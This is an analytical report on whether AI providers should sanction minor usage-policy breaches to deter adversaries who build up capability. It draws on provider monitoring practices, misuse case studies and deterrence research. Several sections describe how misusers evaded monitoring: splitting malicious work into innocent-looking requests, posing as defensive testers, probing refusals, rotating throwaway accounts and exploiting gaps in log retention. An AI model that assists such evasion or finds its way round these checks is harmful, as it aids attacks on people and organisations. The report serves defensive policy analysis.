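# Should AI Providers Act on Minor Misuse to Deter Adversaries Who Build Up Capability?

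## The question, the available sanctions and the argument for enforcement

A provider is a company that runs an AI model and gives others access to it through an app or a programming interface (an API), which lets other software send requests to the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules on what people may do with their models, and must decide how to respond when people break them. Many breaches are small. For example, a ChatGPT user might ask for a phishing template, an email that appears to come from a bank and tells the reader to confirm a password by following a link, so that the sender can steal the reader's login details. OpenAI lists phishing among the kinds of misuse that can lead to a warning, and tells users that it may permanently close their accounts if violations continue.

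The template itself is worth very little, since anyone with an inbox has already received several. The same request could come from a trainer who sends mock phishing emails to office staff, a curious student, a small-time fraudster, or someone who plans to break into a company's network and wants to learn how the model reacts to something mild. The provider can allow the request, have the model decline it, or have the model decline it and also sanction the user.

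Some argue that the provider should act against the user early, because if small breaches have no consequences, malicious users can practise, test the safeguards and work up to dangerous uses undisturbed. The argument concerns capability-building adversaries, malicious users who gain skill, tools or knowledge of the safeguards over many uses, with a more harmful aim. Such users exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes persistent actors who continuously test the company's safeguards and try to get round them. But Anthropic picked those cases because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical misuse, so they don't show how many adversaries began with something like a phishing template.

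### What a provider can see

The text of the conversation is the most informative evidence a provider has, and automated systems check it first. These include classifiers, which label requests or answers as likely breaches. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once during a conversation, each looking for one type of harm. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* adds reasoning models, blocklists, user reports and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Staff then review some of what the automated systems flag. A flag on the phishing template is a guess about the text, and it gives almost no indication of whether the trainer or the intruder wrote it.

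Account history helps more. OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, according to *Your data*, and these may include prompts, answers and classifier results. Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives a retention period of 55 days for the Gemini API. A provider can therefore check whether the template was a customer's first such request this month or the fortieth. If an adversary spreads the practice over half a year, the early logs may be deleted before it ends, unless an earlier flag led the provider to keep them longer.

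Providers also have account details, usage statistics, billing information and the network addresses from which users connect, but all of these can mislead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported OpenAI's finding that the users had hidden behind VPNs, which make traffic appear to come from somewhere else, though OpenAI still traced them to Russia. In one of the cases that Anthropic describes, criminals ran attacks for roughly three weeks on an API key (the credential that identifies a paying customer) stolen from one of their targets, so the account was in a victim's name.

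Many people also reach a model through another company's product, and the provider may then see only that company. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each of their users, to every request. If suspicious cybersecurity traffic passes a set threshold and the requests carry no such codes, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation.

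OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that under a zero-retention contract, the company keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request. Automated checks still run on each exchange, but the company cannot compare exchanges over time, and a build-up of capability shows only in that comparison. Anthropic considered this problem serious enough to change its terms. From June 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required even zero-retention customers to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted its most capable models. One of the company's reasons was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards.

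Customers in banking, health care and other regulated industries objected, and both companies have since sought a compromise. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and the company receives only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the stored data in the customer's own cloud account and sends flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic plans to roll that system out in phases beginning in autumn 2026, according to its *Covered Models*. Where such systems run, automated monitoring can again detect a slow escalation, but only the customer's staff can read the underlying text.

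Contracts cannot fix two gaps in what providers can see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work, so any one provider may see only part of it. Users can also avoid providers altogether with an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compared the usage rules of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Developers rarely explained how they enforced them, and those who released their models for download had few ways of monitoring use. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a survey from the period of GPT-4, likewise identified no reliable way to oversee a model after its release for download. Providers have since published much more about enforcement on their own services, but downloaded models are still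 as hard to oversee as they were.

### The possible responses, from lightest to heaviest

For the phishing template, a provider's options run from doing nothing to calling the police.

1. Ignore it. The model writes the email and the user hears nothing more. The provider may still keep the flag and watch what the account does next.

2. Block the request. The model declines, or a filter stops the answer. There are softer versions: when a classifier suspects spam or malware, Anthropic can slip extra instructions into the model's hidden prompt to steer its reply, and OpenAI can hold an answer back while it runs a further check.

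3. Warn the user. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that the company warns people whose prompts it believes break its rules. For API customers it ties the warnings to thresholds across the entire account, so one stray request need not trigger anything.

4. Restrict the account for a time. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes more sensitive filters which the company may place on repeat violators and lift after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI, in guidance from June 2026, described extra checks on every request from an account that had recently sent many risky-looking cybersecurity or biology requests. Temporary suspension, which both OpenAI and Google use, sits at the heavy end of this step.

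5. Check identity, by demanding that users prove who they are before they gain or keep access. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, a process that typically takes under five minutes. The trainer may find this a nuisance. For a fraudster who depends on staying anonymous it could be worse than a warning.

6. Ban the user, meaning permanent closure of the account. OpenAI may go further and, in the words of OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), take in "banning other accounts of the same user" and steps against new ones. Google calls closure a last resort, and it can extend to the user's other Google services.

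7. Refer the user to the police. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, a standard that a phishing template comes nowhere near.

Providers do not always apply these sanctions one step at a time. For hazardous requests to GPT-5, chiefly in biology and chemistry, OpenAI first returns an error and emails a warning to an organisation that repeatedly hits high-risk thresholds, then withdraws access if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. An individual end user whom OpenAI judges with high confidence to have broken the rules loses access immediately, and the company says it cannot currently reverse such a block. In general, it weighs legal requirements, the severity of the violation and the user's record. Clifford described a similar sequence years ago, starting with a flag, then a warning, reduced access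 and perhaps a ban. So providers already punish *repeated* small breaches. It is still disputed how early they should start, and whether starting early would deter the adversaries of concern.

### What makes misuse minor

Low-severity misuse is use that breaks a provider's rules but, taken alone, would cause little harm. "Alone" is ambiguous because a provider can judge severity by the message, by the account or by a group of accounts, and the answers can differ.

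One phishing template is minor, but forty in a week, each naming a different employee of the same hospital, are preparation for an attack, even though none is worse than the first. OpenAI makes the same point about violence, saying that a seemingly harmless message may be part of a worrying pattern within one long conversation or across several.

Groups of accounts raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts, which were trivial on their own. The posts led to a cluster of accounts promoting a supposed think tank in Israel, whose website carried copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign appears to have reached relatively small audiences. Someone who looked at only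 one account and a handful of posts would not have detected it. Anthropic looks for such cases by having a model summarise individual interactions and then analysing the summaries, which can reveal conduct that breaks the rules only in aggregate.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* quotes OpenAI as saying that it concentrates on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". When OpenAI closes the account with forty templates, it is responding to serious misuse made up of minor acts, so the closure is little evidence about whether a single template deserves a sanction. The hard case, which the view under examination has to justify sanctioning, is a breach that looks minor at every level: a mild message from an account with a clean history and no known link to any group.

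### Deterrence, denial and incapacitation

A sanction can prevent misuse in three ways. Deterrence prevents an act because the person expects to be caught and punished. Denial makes the attempt fail, for example by blocking the request. Incapacitation takes away the person's means of doing it again, for example by closing the account.

A ban can deny, incapacitate and deter at once. If a provider bans the small-time fraudster, requests from the closed account fail, which is denial, and the fraudster loses a tool until they get a new account, which is incapacitation. If the fraudster, or an acquaintance who hears about the ban, decides that the next attempt isn't worth the trouble, that is deterrence. Only deterrence can reach people the provider never catches, but it also requires the most from them, because they must know the sanction exists, think it likely enough to worry about, and mind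 losing what it takes away.

The lighter responses are easier to classify as denial or deterrence. A refusal denies the user something, but it delays them by only a few seconds, so it can hardly deter anyone. Filters that tighten without notice cannot deter at all, since the user does not know about them. A warning takes nothing away, and any deterrent effect it has comes from the threat of something worse.

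Deterrence is also the hardest of the three to observe, because when it works, people don't send the requests. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That figure includes bans for breaching its terms and regional restrictions as well as for misuse, and it doesn't count users who were deterred. A provider may have good reason to ban people for denial or incapacitation even if bans do not deter adversaries who build up capability. This report is concerned with deterrence.

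### The argument in five premises

Advocates of early enforcement seldom spell out their reasoning. Stated in full, their argument needs five premises to show that providers should act on minor misuse to deter adversaries who build up capability.

1. Serious misuse grows out of minor misuse. The users who go on to do real damage pass through a stage of small breaches, and do so where a provider could step in. "Do serious misusers begin with minor violations?" tests this, partly with Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity.

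2. Providers can detect the minor kind. The blind spots described above already limit this premise, and "Certainty, severity and speed of punishment" asks how likely detection must be before anyone takes notice.

3. Sanctions change these users' choices. The same section examines what deterrence research has found about punishment in general. "Does punishing minor offences prevent serious ones?" turns to the narrower and more doubtful step from small offences to large ones.

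4. Those whom a provider sanctions do not simply go elsewhere. The term for this is displacement, the movement of misuse to another account, model or provider after enforcement. "What a ban costs a user who can open another account" and "Where banned users go" deal with it.

5. The gain exceeds the cost to legitimate users. Some of them will be false positives, people or requests that the provider has wrongly flagged as misuse, like the trainer with the mock emails. "The cost to legitimate users" weighs that burden and the means of easing it, such as trusted access programmes for vetted users. "Watching, banning and reporting to police" looks at another price of acting early: a provider that closes an account can no longer learn from it.

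The argument for enforcement needs all of its premises to be true, but the consequences differ depending on which one is false. If sanctions do not change adversaries' choices, they do not deter, but a provider could still defend the same bans as incapacitation, provided that replacing an account is slow or expensive. If a banned fraudster moves to a rival's model, the public is no safer, though a provider that cares only about its own platform could call the ban a success. The argument suffers most if it is wrong about where dangerous users develop their skills. If they mostly arrive already skilled, or practise on downloaded models, then punishing small breaches mainly affects people who were never going to do much harm.

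## Do serious misusers begin with minor violations?

The argument for early enforcement starts from the claim that serious misuse grows out of minor misuse, at a point where a provider could step in. Two different patterns would make that claim look true. A user who starts by asking for a phishing template may later break into networks. Or a user who already breaks into networks may ask for a phishing template, because attacks involve a lot of routine work. Sanctioning the minor request might persuade the first user to stop, but it comes late for the second, who is already attacking people.

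### Practice, probing and assembly

Minor uses can add up to something worse in three ways. A user can practice, with each task teaching them something for the next or leaving them with a better tool. They can probe the safeguards to learn what is allowed. They can also collect parts that look harmless and combine them into something harmful. One adversary may do all three, but each leaves different traces, and a policy of punishing small breaches would not catch them equally well.

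Practice comes closest to what advocates of early enforcement have in mind, and one case documents it fairly well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a person with limited coding skills who used Claude to build tools for doxing (finding and publishing someone's private details) and for remote access to other people's computers. One toolkit started with basic functions, probably taken from existing software, and ended up with facial recognition and dark web searches. A malware builder grew from a simple script generator into a graphical application whose output could evade security software. Anthropic banned the account.

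However, Anthropic did not confirm that the person used the malware on anyone, and it wrote only that AI could *potentially* speed up the move from low-level activity to serious crime. The starting point also wasn't especially minor, since a crude malware generator breaks the rules more plainly than a phishing template does. The person's tools improved, but it is unclear whether the person learned much. This affects what a ban achieves, because a user who has learned to write malware keeps the skill after losing the account, while one who relied on the model keeps only the files.

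The clearest case of probing is in the report Anthropic published in September 2026. A laboratory that wanted to train its own model on Claude's output sent more than 12,000 test requests, most of which failed, and then used what worked in a larger campaign.

A failed request does no harm, so each of those tests was, on its own, about as minor as misuse gets. Together, though, they showed the laboratory where the safeguards were weak. Blocking cannot fully solve this, because each refusal gives the user information, and a provider that only blocks lets the user keep collecting it without penalty. That is a good reason to add some sanction to the refusal. But the laboratory presumably ran the tests because it already meant to use the results, so it was hardly a minor offender who gradually moved on to something worse. A sanction would have had to make its existing plan less worthwhile, which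 is harder than discouraging someone from forming one.

Probing also happens within a single task. A user in China, apparently a police academy student, asked Claude for a weekly report of the kind authorities use to suppress unrest. Claude refused, but after the user prompted it again, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens as targets for police "control". The refused request and the serious misuse were part of the same task, so there was no separate early stage in which a provider could have intervened.

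OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case of assembly. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts after linking them to Russian-speaking criminals, partly through evidence of their activities that the users had posted in a Telegram channel for such groups. ChatGPT refused their openly malicious requests, so the operator asked for pieces of code that are not malicious in themselves and probably combined them elsewhere into tools for stealing passwords. The same code recurred across conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of steady development rather than occasional testing. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the group any capability that was not available from public sources.

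When someone assembles a harmful project from small requests, many of those requests break no rules, so a policy of punishing minor violations would not apply to them. Anthropic encountered this with a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, who used Claude to obtain restricted goods for what were probably Russian government and defence customers. The manager used it for price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, and Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane on its own.

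In other cases, the harmless requests come alongside visible violations. An Iranian operator who used Claude to build spyware and fake login pages worked through free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less effective when the operator split the work into innocent-looking web-development jobs and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Early enforcement could have acted on the refused requests if someone had connected the 16 organisations.

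Some users try to prevent anyone from making such connections. In OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025), a Russian-speaking malware developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it for a new one. One of those conversations was about a faulty web request, a routine programming problem. Sanctions that grow heavier with an account's record would never have escalated, because no account had a record. OpenAI nevertheless caught the developer through its general detection of cyber abuse, at what looked like an early stage, and had the malware removed from the site that hosted it.

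Another kind of case looks like assembly but involves no build-up. A China-based app studio, which Anthropic labels GTG-15001, ran more than 20 dating apps that advertised their profiles as human, although Claude played most of them. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 artificial personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to continue the conversations. The studio also hired people to handle video calls so that suspicious customers would see a real person.

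The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no exchange showed the deception or the charges. But the exchanges were part of the fraud from the first message, and there was no earlier period of petty misuse when a warning might have changed the studio's mind.

### Adversaries who arrive with their skills

The most dangerous users in the providers' reports mostly do not seem to have started with minor misuse. The best-known example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a well-resourced Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, which targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and breached a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate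 cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. Software they had built around the model split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. The AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

This was also assembly, but a machine did the dividing and joining, and it could send several requests a second. Anthropic noticed the group in mid-September 2025, when the sustained activity triggered detection, and spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Anthropic's public report includes no earlier minor violations by the group, though there may have been some.

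A Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, fits the definition of a capability-building adversary more closely. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking team backed by the Russian state. The group used AI agents to check whether security products had started to detect its malware. When they had, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The group then used it against targets that included Ukrainian and other European government bodies.

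The group became better equipped with each round of that cycle, through many small technical steps. But these steps were not minor violations, and they tested other companies' security products, not Claude's safeguards. Anthropic's investigators found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations. A warning for a mild breach would have gone to a state espionage service that was already carrying out operations.

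Established hacking groups can also commit minor violations. In October 2025, OpenAI described ChatGPT accounts that overlapped with hacking operations already reported by the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. The operators' targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks, yet they mainly used ChatGPT to help write phishing messages and debug their tools, which made existing routines a little faster. Judged by their requests alone, they would have seemed little more serious than a small-time fraudster. Banning them over a phishing email might well have been worthwhile as incapacitation, but they were already dangerous, so a ban could not have stopped them from becoming so.

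Training often happens where no provider can see it. Two members of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations, were undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. They presumably learned much of their trade through their studies and, in one case, the internship.

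Where a provider does have earlier history, it may contain little relevant misuse. A small freelance team in Russia, GTG-27005, opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026, and in mid-May 2026 it began using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Of the nine accounts that Anthropic traced to the team, eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. The team did break another rule, since Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia and the members hid their location by routing traffic through rented servers. Whether this counts as an early minor violation depends partly on the definition. It caused little harm by itself, but it shows only that the members wanted to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it, and many people who want the same thing will never build attack drones.

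Some serious misusers have no record of their own. A lone French-speaking hacktivist, using only stolen API keys, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month and breached at least 14 of 42 targets.

Providers publish the cases they find notable, so these cases cannot show how common each route to serious misuse is. Learning about typical offenders requires a larger sample.

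### What 832 banned accounts show

The largest published sample comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards or Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts, and the researchers chose them from a larger set of bans because the evidence was detailed enough to analyse. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

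Every account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, built from three signals: the threat profile of the person behind it, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the impact, whether observed or only possible. Cybersecurity specialists traditionally multiply such factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Multiplying the factors gives zero risk if any factor is zero. This makes sense for a forecast, since an attack that lacks an essential ingredient will fail. Guru and colleagues add the signals instead, because they wanted to know which accounts deserve a defender's attention, and a zero can mislead for that purpose.

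One of their examples is an inexperienced user who, while playing with a coding tool, accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself. Because the user intends no harm, multiplying the scores gives a risk of zero, even though the program works. To use invented numbers, an account that scores 0 for threat profile, 30 for the model's contribution and 30 for impact gets 60 if the scores are added and 0 if they are multiplied. Their other example is an actor with clear malicious intent and working malware but no known victim, whom they want detection systems to catch early.

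Because the score is a sum, it does not predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who did moderate damage may get the same middling score as someone with alarming intentions who hurt nobody. So "medium risk or higher" in this study does not mean the same as serious misuse.

Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69 percent) used the model to develop capabilities, and 560 of those wrote malware. "Develop capabilities" is ATT&CK's name for making the tools of an attack beforehand, so an account could enter the category by asking for a single piece of malware. The figure shows that most of these users made something, but not whether they got better at it over time, and Guru and colleagues do not report the order in which any account used its techniques.

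The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Phishing fell by 8.6 percent and tool building by 12 percent, while searching for user accounts inside a network, which an intruder does after getting in, rose by 8.9 percent. An advocate of early enforcement could easily read this as offenders moving from preparation to attack.

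But Guru and colleagues compared two groups of accounts, one from each half of the year, and did not follow anyone from the first into the second. The rise could have happened without any user changing. More dangerous people may have signed up. Anthropic's models also improved during the year, and because the score includes the model's contribution, the same person making the same request could have scored higher in 2026 than in 2025. Guru and colleagues add that better detection may have caught accounts that would have escaped before. They still think something real changed, because users with low or middling skills had begun to ask for help inside live networks. That may be right, but it would be a change in the population of offenders, and it doesn't show what happened to any individual.

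Most of the rise also seems to have been low on the scale. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual survey of security incidents, used eleven months of the same Anthropic data, covering 793 threat actors. According to Munera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), less than 1 percent of them, at most seven, were rated high or critical risk. If both publications use the same risk levels, nearly all of the increase from 33.5 to 56.1 percent was a shift from low to medium risk.

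The study is more useful on how to recognise a dangerous account. Guru and colleagues checked whether skilled users were riskier, after taking skill out of the risk score so that it would not be compared with itself. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it shows that about 8 percent of the variation in risk goes along with skill. The number of different techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with risk, or about 7 percent. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques hardly separates the two groups.

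Such measures can fail badly, as they did with GTG-1002. The group received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. It stood out because its software let Claude chain the techniques together without human help. At the other end of the skill range, Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal with only basic coding ability sold AI-generated ransomware, malware that locks victims' files until they pay.

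These weak correlations count against the idea that dangerous users typically build up their abilities slowly. If they did, we would expect the riskiest accounts to belong to people who had become skilled or had tried a bit of everything, and neither is true to any great extent. A capable model does the difficult parts itself, so a malicious user needs less practice before doing damage, and the provider has less time to notice. The user still needs surrounding software, which takes many rounds of trial and error to build, but anyone can now download public frameworks that supply much of it, as Anthropic pointed out in September 2026.

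The results also don't support the idea that a phishing template is an early sign of more serious misuse. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts used targeted phishing about equally often. The best marker of high risk was moving from machine to machine inside a network after a break-in, which is not a minor violation. The 54 accounts that used the model for this averaged 56.4 on the risk scale, against 46.8 for the whole sample.

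The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and banned, so it leaves out people who asked for a phishing template once and never did anything worse, as well as those who did serious harm without anyone noticing. It is also a sample of accounts rather than people. A user who spreads work over many accounts could appear many times, or not at all if no single account held enough detail. The trade in accounts created in bulk makes it even harder to match accounts to people.

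### Looking back and looking forward

The claim that serious misusers begin with minor violations can mean two things, which call for different evidence. It can mean that most people who commit serious misuse committed minor violations first. A provider can measure the proportion who did, the prior-violation share, by looking back through the records of its worst offenders. The claim can also mean that people who commit minor violations tend to go on to serious misuse. A provider can measure the proportion who do, the escalation share, by tracking what everyone who committed a minor violation did afterward.

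Because minor violators vastly outnumber serious ones, nearly every serious misuser could have a minor violation on file even if hardly any minor violators ever did anything worse. Similarly, most burglars probably broke a school rule at some point, but very few pupils who break school rules become burglars. Case studies can mislead here because they always start from the serious offender. A case study of a malware developer who began with simple scripts, for example, leaves out everyone else who wrote simple scripts.

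The argument for early enforcement depends on both the prior-violation share (how many serious misusers first committed minor violations) and the escalation share (how many minor violators go on to serious misuse). If the prior-violation share is low, acting on minor violations will miss most serious misusers, who start some other way or use someone else's account. If the escalation share is low, the provider will reach serious misusers, but nearly all of its sanctions will fall on users who would never have escalated. That might be acceptable if the sanction is light, such as a warning, and the harm it prevents is very large. It is much harder to accept for bans.

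No provider appears to have published either figure. The closest is from Verizon's analysis, in which fewer than 1 percent of actors reached the top two risk levels. Everyone in that sample had already done enough for Anthropic to ban them for cyber misuse, so the figure doesn't show how often minor violators escalate. Nor did anyone follow these actors over time, and a ban cuts short whatever a person would have done next on that account. Still, almost none of these well-documented accounts, all banned for malicious hacking, ranked among the most dangerous, and it would be surprising if the share were higher among people whose worst act was a phishing template.

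Individual cases are the only evidence on what share of serious misusers had earlier violations, and they are mixed. The novice malware author had a visible early stage. Anthropic mentions none for GTG-1002, and most of the Russian drone team's accounts did only legitimate work. Where no earlier violation is known, there may have been one on another account or with a different company.

Providers could get better evidence from their own records. Anthropic could count how many of the accounts it banned for serious misuse had drawn a minor flag earlier. It would need to compare that share with the share among other accounts of the same age and level of use, because anyone who uses a model heavily for programming will set off a classifier now and then.

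The share of minor violators who escalate to serious misuse would take longer to measure. A provider would list every account that drew a minor flag in a given month and check a year later how many had escalated. The result would be too low, since users who escalate may do so on a new account or with another provider's model. It would also depend on how the provider had treated these users, as some of those who stopped might have done so because of a warning.

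## Certainty, severity and speed of punishment

Even if some minor violators are on their way to something worse, a sanction deters them only if it changes what they decide to do next. Most research on whether sanctions do this comes from criminology, where the subjects are burglars, drunk drivers and probationers. Whether the findings apply to users of AI models depends on why punishment worked in the cases where it did.

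### From Beccaria to Becker

Deterrence theory goes back to the Italian Enlightenment. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), Beccaria argued that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a severe one people hope to escape. He thought that "examples of impunity" fed this hope. Advocates of early enforcement similarly believe that when a provider tolerates misuse, it encourages people to hope they will escape punishment.

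Beccaria also wanted punishment to be mild. He wrote that the harm to the offender need only exceed the expected gain from the crime, counting both the certainty of punishment and the loss of the gain itself. He considered anything harsher tyrannical. His book closes with a rule, quoted by Harcourt (2013) in *Beccaria's On Crimes and Punishments*, that punishment should also be public and speedy. Speed mattered because it would help people connect the crime with its penalty more clearly, according to *Cesare Beccaria Was a Trail Blazer on Capital Punishment*, an essay on Libertarianism.org.

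Two centuries later, the economist Becker (1974) gave the idea a mathematical form. *Crime and Punishment* assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else.

Suppose that an offence brings a gain *G*, that the probability of punishment is *p*, and that the punishment costs the offender *f*. The simplest case is a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome and would as soon lose $10 for certain as face a one-in-two chance of losing $20. Leaving aside what else they could do with their time, this person offends if

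G > p × f

Here *p* is the certainty of punishment and *f* is its severity. Speed does not appear at all.

For a banned user, *f* is the replacement cost, meaning the money, time and effort needed to regain access. Suppose it is $20. If a violation carries a 5 percent chance of a ban, its expected cost is 0.05 × $20 = $1. If the provider raises that chance tenfold, to 50 percent, the expected cost rises to $10. Even if every violation led to a ban, the expected cost would be only $20, which is trivial to a fraudster who hopes to make $1,000 from a phishing campaign.

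This is a little unfair to the provider, because a ban may come before the fraudster has made any money. If every ban also wipes out the gain, the fraudster offends as long as

(1 − p) × G > p × f

At a 50 percent chance of a ban, the left side is $500 and the right side is $10. The provider would have to catch about 98 percent of attempts before the campaign stopped being worthwhile. At that point, nearly all of the effect comes from denial, meaning that the attempts fail, and very little comes from the threat of losing a $20 account.

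Unlike this fraudster, adversaries who build up capability may commit many violations before they gain anything, which strengthens the case for early enforcement. If an intruder needs 40 recognisable violations to learn enough for a $1,000 job, and each carries a 5 percent chance of a ban, the expected cost is 40 × $1 = $40. At 50 percent it is $400, which the intruder could hardly ignore. So small sanctions can add up against someone who practises, but only if the provider can recognise the practice requests as violations.

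In Becker's model, certainty and severity matter equally to a risk-neutral person, since a 10 percent chance of losing $200 and a 20 percent chance of losing $100 both cost $20 on average. A risk-averse person is deterred more by the rarer, larger loss. People with experience of the courts commonly believed that offenders respond more to certainty than to severity. Becker concluded that if this is true, offenders must enjoy risk, at least over the range of punishments they face.

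Catching people is expensive, so it can look cheaper to catch a few and punish them heavily. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin, 2009) describes how this reasoning led Becker to favour a low probability of punishment and long sentences for risk-averse offenders. A provider can hardly follow that advice, because the heaviest penalty it can impose on its own is closing an account.

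### What the studies of punishment found

Nagin's *Deterrence* makes a narrower claim than Beccaria's. Nagin interprets the evidence as showing that the certainty of being caught deters people, not the severity of the punishment that follows. He relies on five studies for the evidence on imprisonment.

The clearest success concerned unpaid fines. *The Miracle of the Cells* (Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski, 2008) randomly assigned 198 people on probation in New Jersey, all far behind on fines and restitution, to three groups. One continued with ordinary supervision, one received a formal notice threatening jail, and one received the notice along with community service and help finding work.

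*The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman 2017) reports that 13 percent of those under ordinary supervision eventually paid everything they owed, compared with 39 percent of those who received only the notice and 34 percent of those who also got the community service and job support. The extra measures made no detectable difference, so the threat of jail probably caused the increase. Nagin notes that the study's title credits the cells, not certainty alone. He takes this as a reminder that certainty deters only if it leads to "a distasteful consequence", though the consequence need not be harsh.

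Threats of much heavier punishment have had much less effect. California's "three strikes" law made a third conviction punishable by 25 years to life if the earlier two were for serious or violent crimes. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had stood trial twice for such crimes but had only one strike. According to Nagin, arrest rates were about 20 percent lower among those with two strikes, a moderate effect for such a severe penalty.

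Roodman obtained the data and doubts even that. The people with two strikes had fewer earlier arrests, 7.57 on average against 8.53, so they may already have been less inclined to offend. The difference in later arrests was largely confined to drug offences, and was only 0.3 percent for the major violent and property crimes in the FBI's standard statistics.

The other three studies on Nagin's list found no deterrent effect. Project Exile in Richmond, Virginia, sent people with felony records who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were far longer, but this had no apparent effect on gun killings. In Florida, people move from juvenile to adult court at 18, so the likely punishment increases abruptly. David Lee and Justin McCrary used the records of about 64,000 young people to look for a sudden drop in offending at that birthday, and found a tiny one that could easily have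 been chance.

Randi Hjalmarsson found in a national survey that young men's estimate of the chance of going to jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age at which their state treats people as adults. They had noticed the change, at least to some extent, but there was no convincing sign that they offended less.

The evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime comes mainly from policing. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force, and street robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed less. In Minneapolis, 3 percent of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd chose some of these hot spots at random, doubled patrols there on average, and found that crime calls fell by 6 to 13 percent.

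Nagin thinks police deter people mostly as "sentinels", whose presence stops a crime before it starts. He found no sign that answering calls faster helps catch offenders, and thought better investigation probably adds little too. A provider's classifiers are a poor substitute for sentinels because users can't see them. Fraud, which resembles a phishing campaign more closely than street robbery does, also changed less than robbery when the Danish police disappeared.

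### Detection without a penalty

The word "certainty" covers several steps. Nagin points out that the chance of punishment is a product of probabilities: that the police catch the offender, that a prosecution follows, that the court convicts, and that it imposes a sentence. The equivalent for a provider would be

p = P(detect) × P(confirm, once detected) × P(sanction, once confirmed)

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider detects 20 percent of minor violations, its staff confirm half of those, and it sanctions one in ten of the confirmed cases. The chance that a violation is sanctioned is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 percent. If the provider sanctioned every confirmed case, the chance would rise to 10 percent with no increase in detection.

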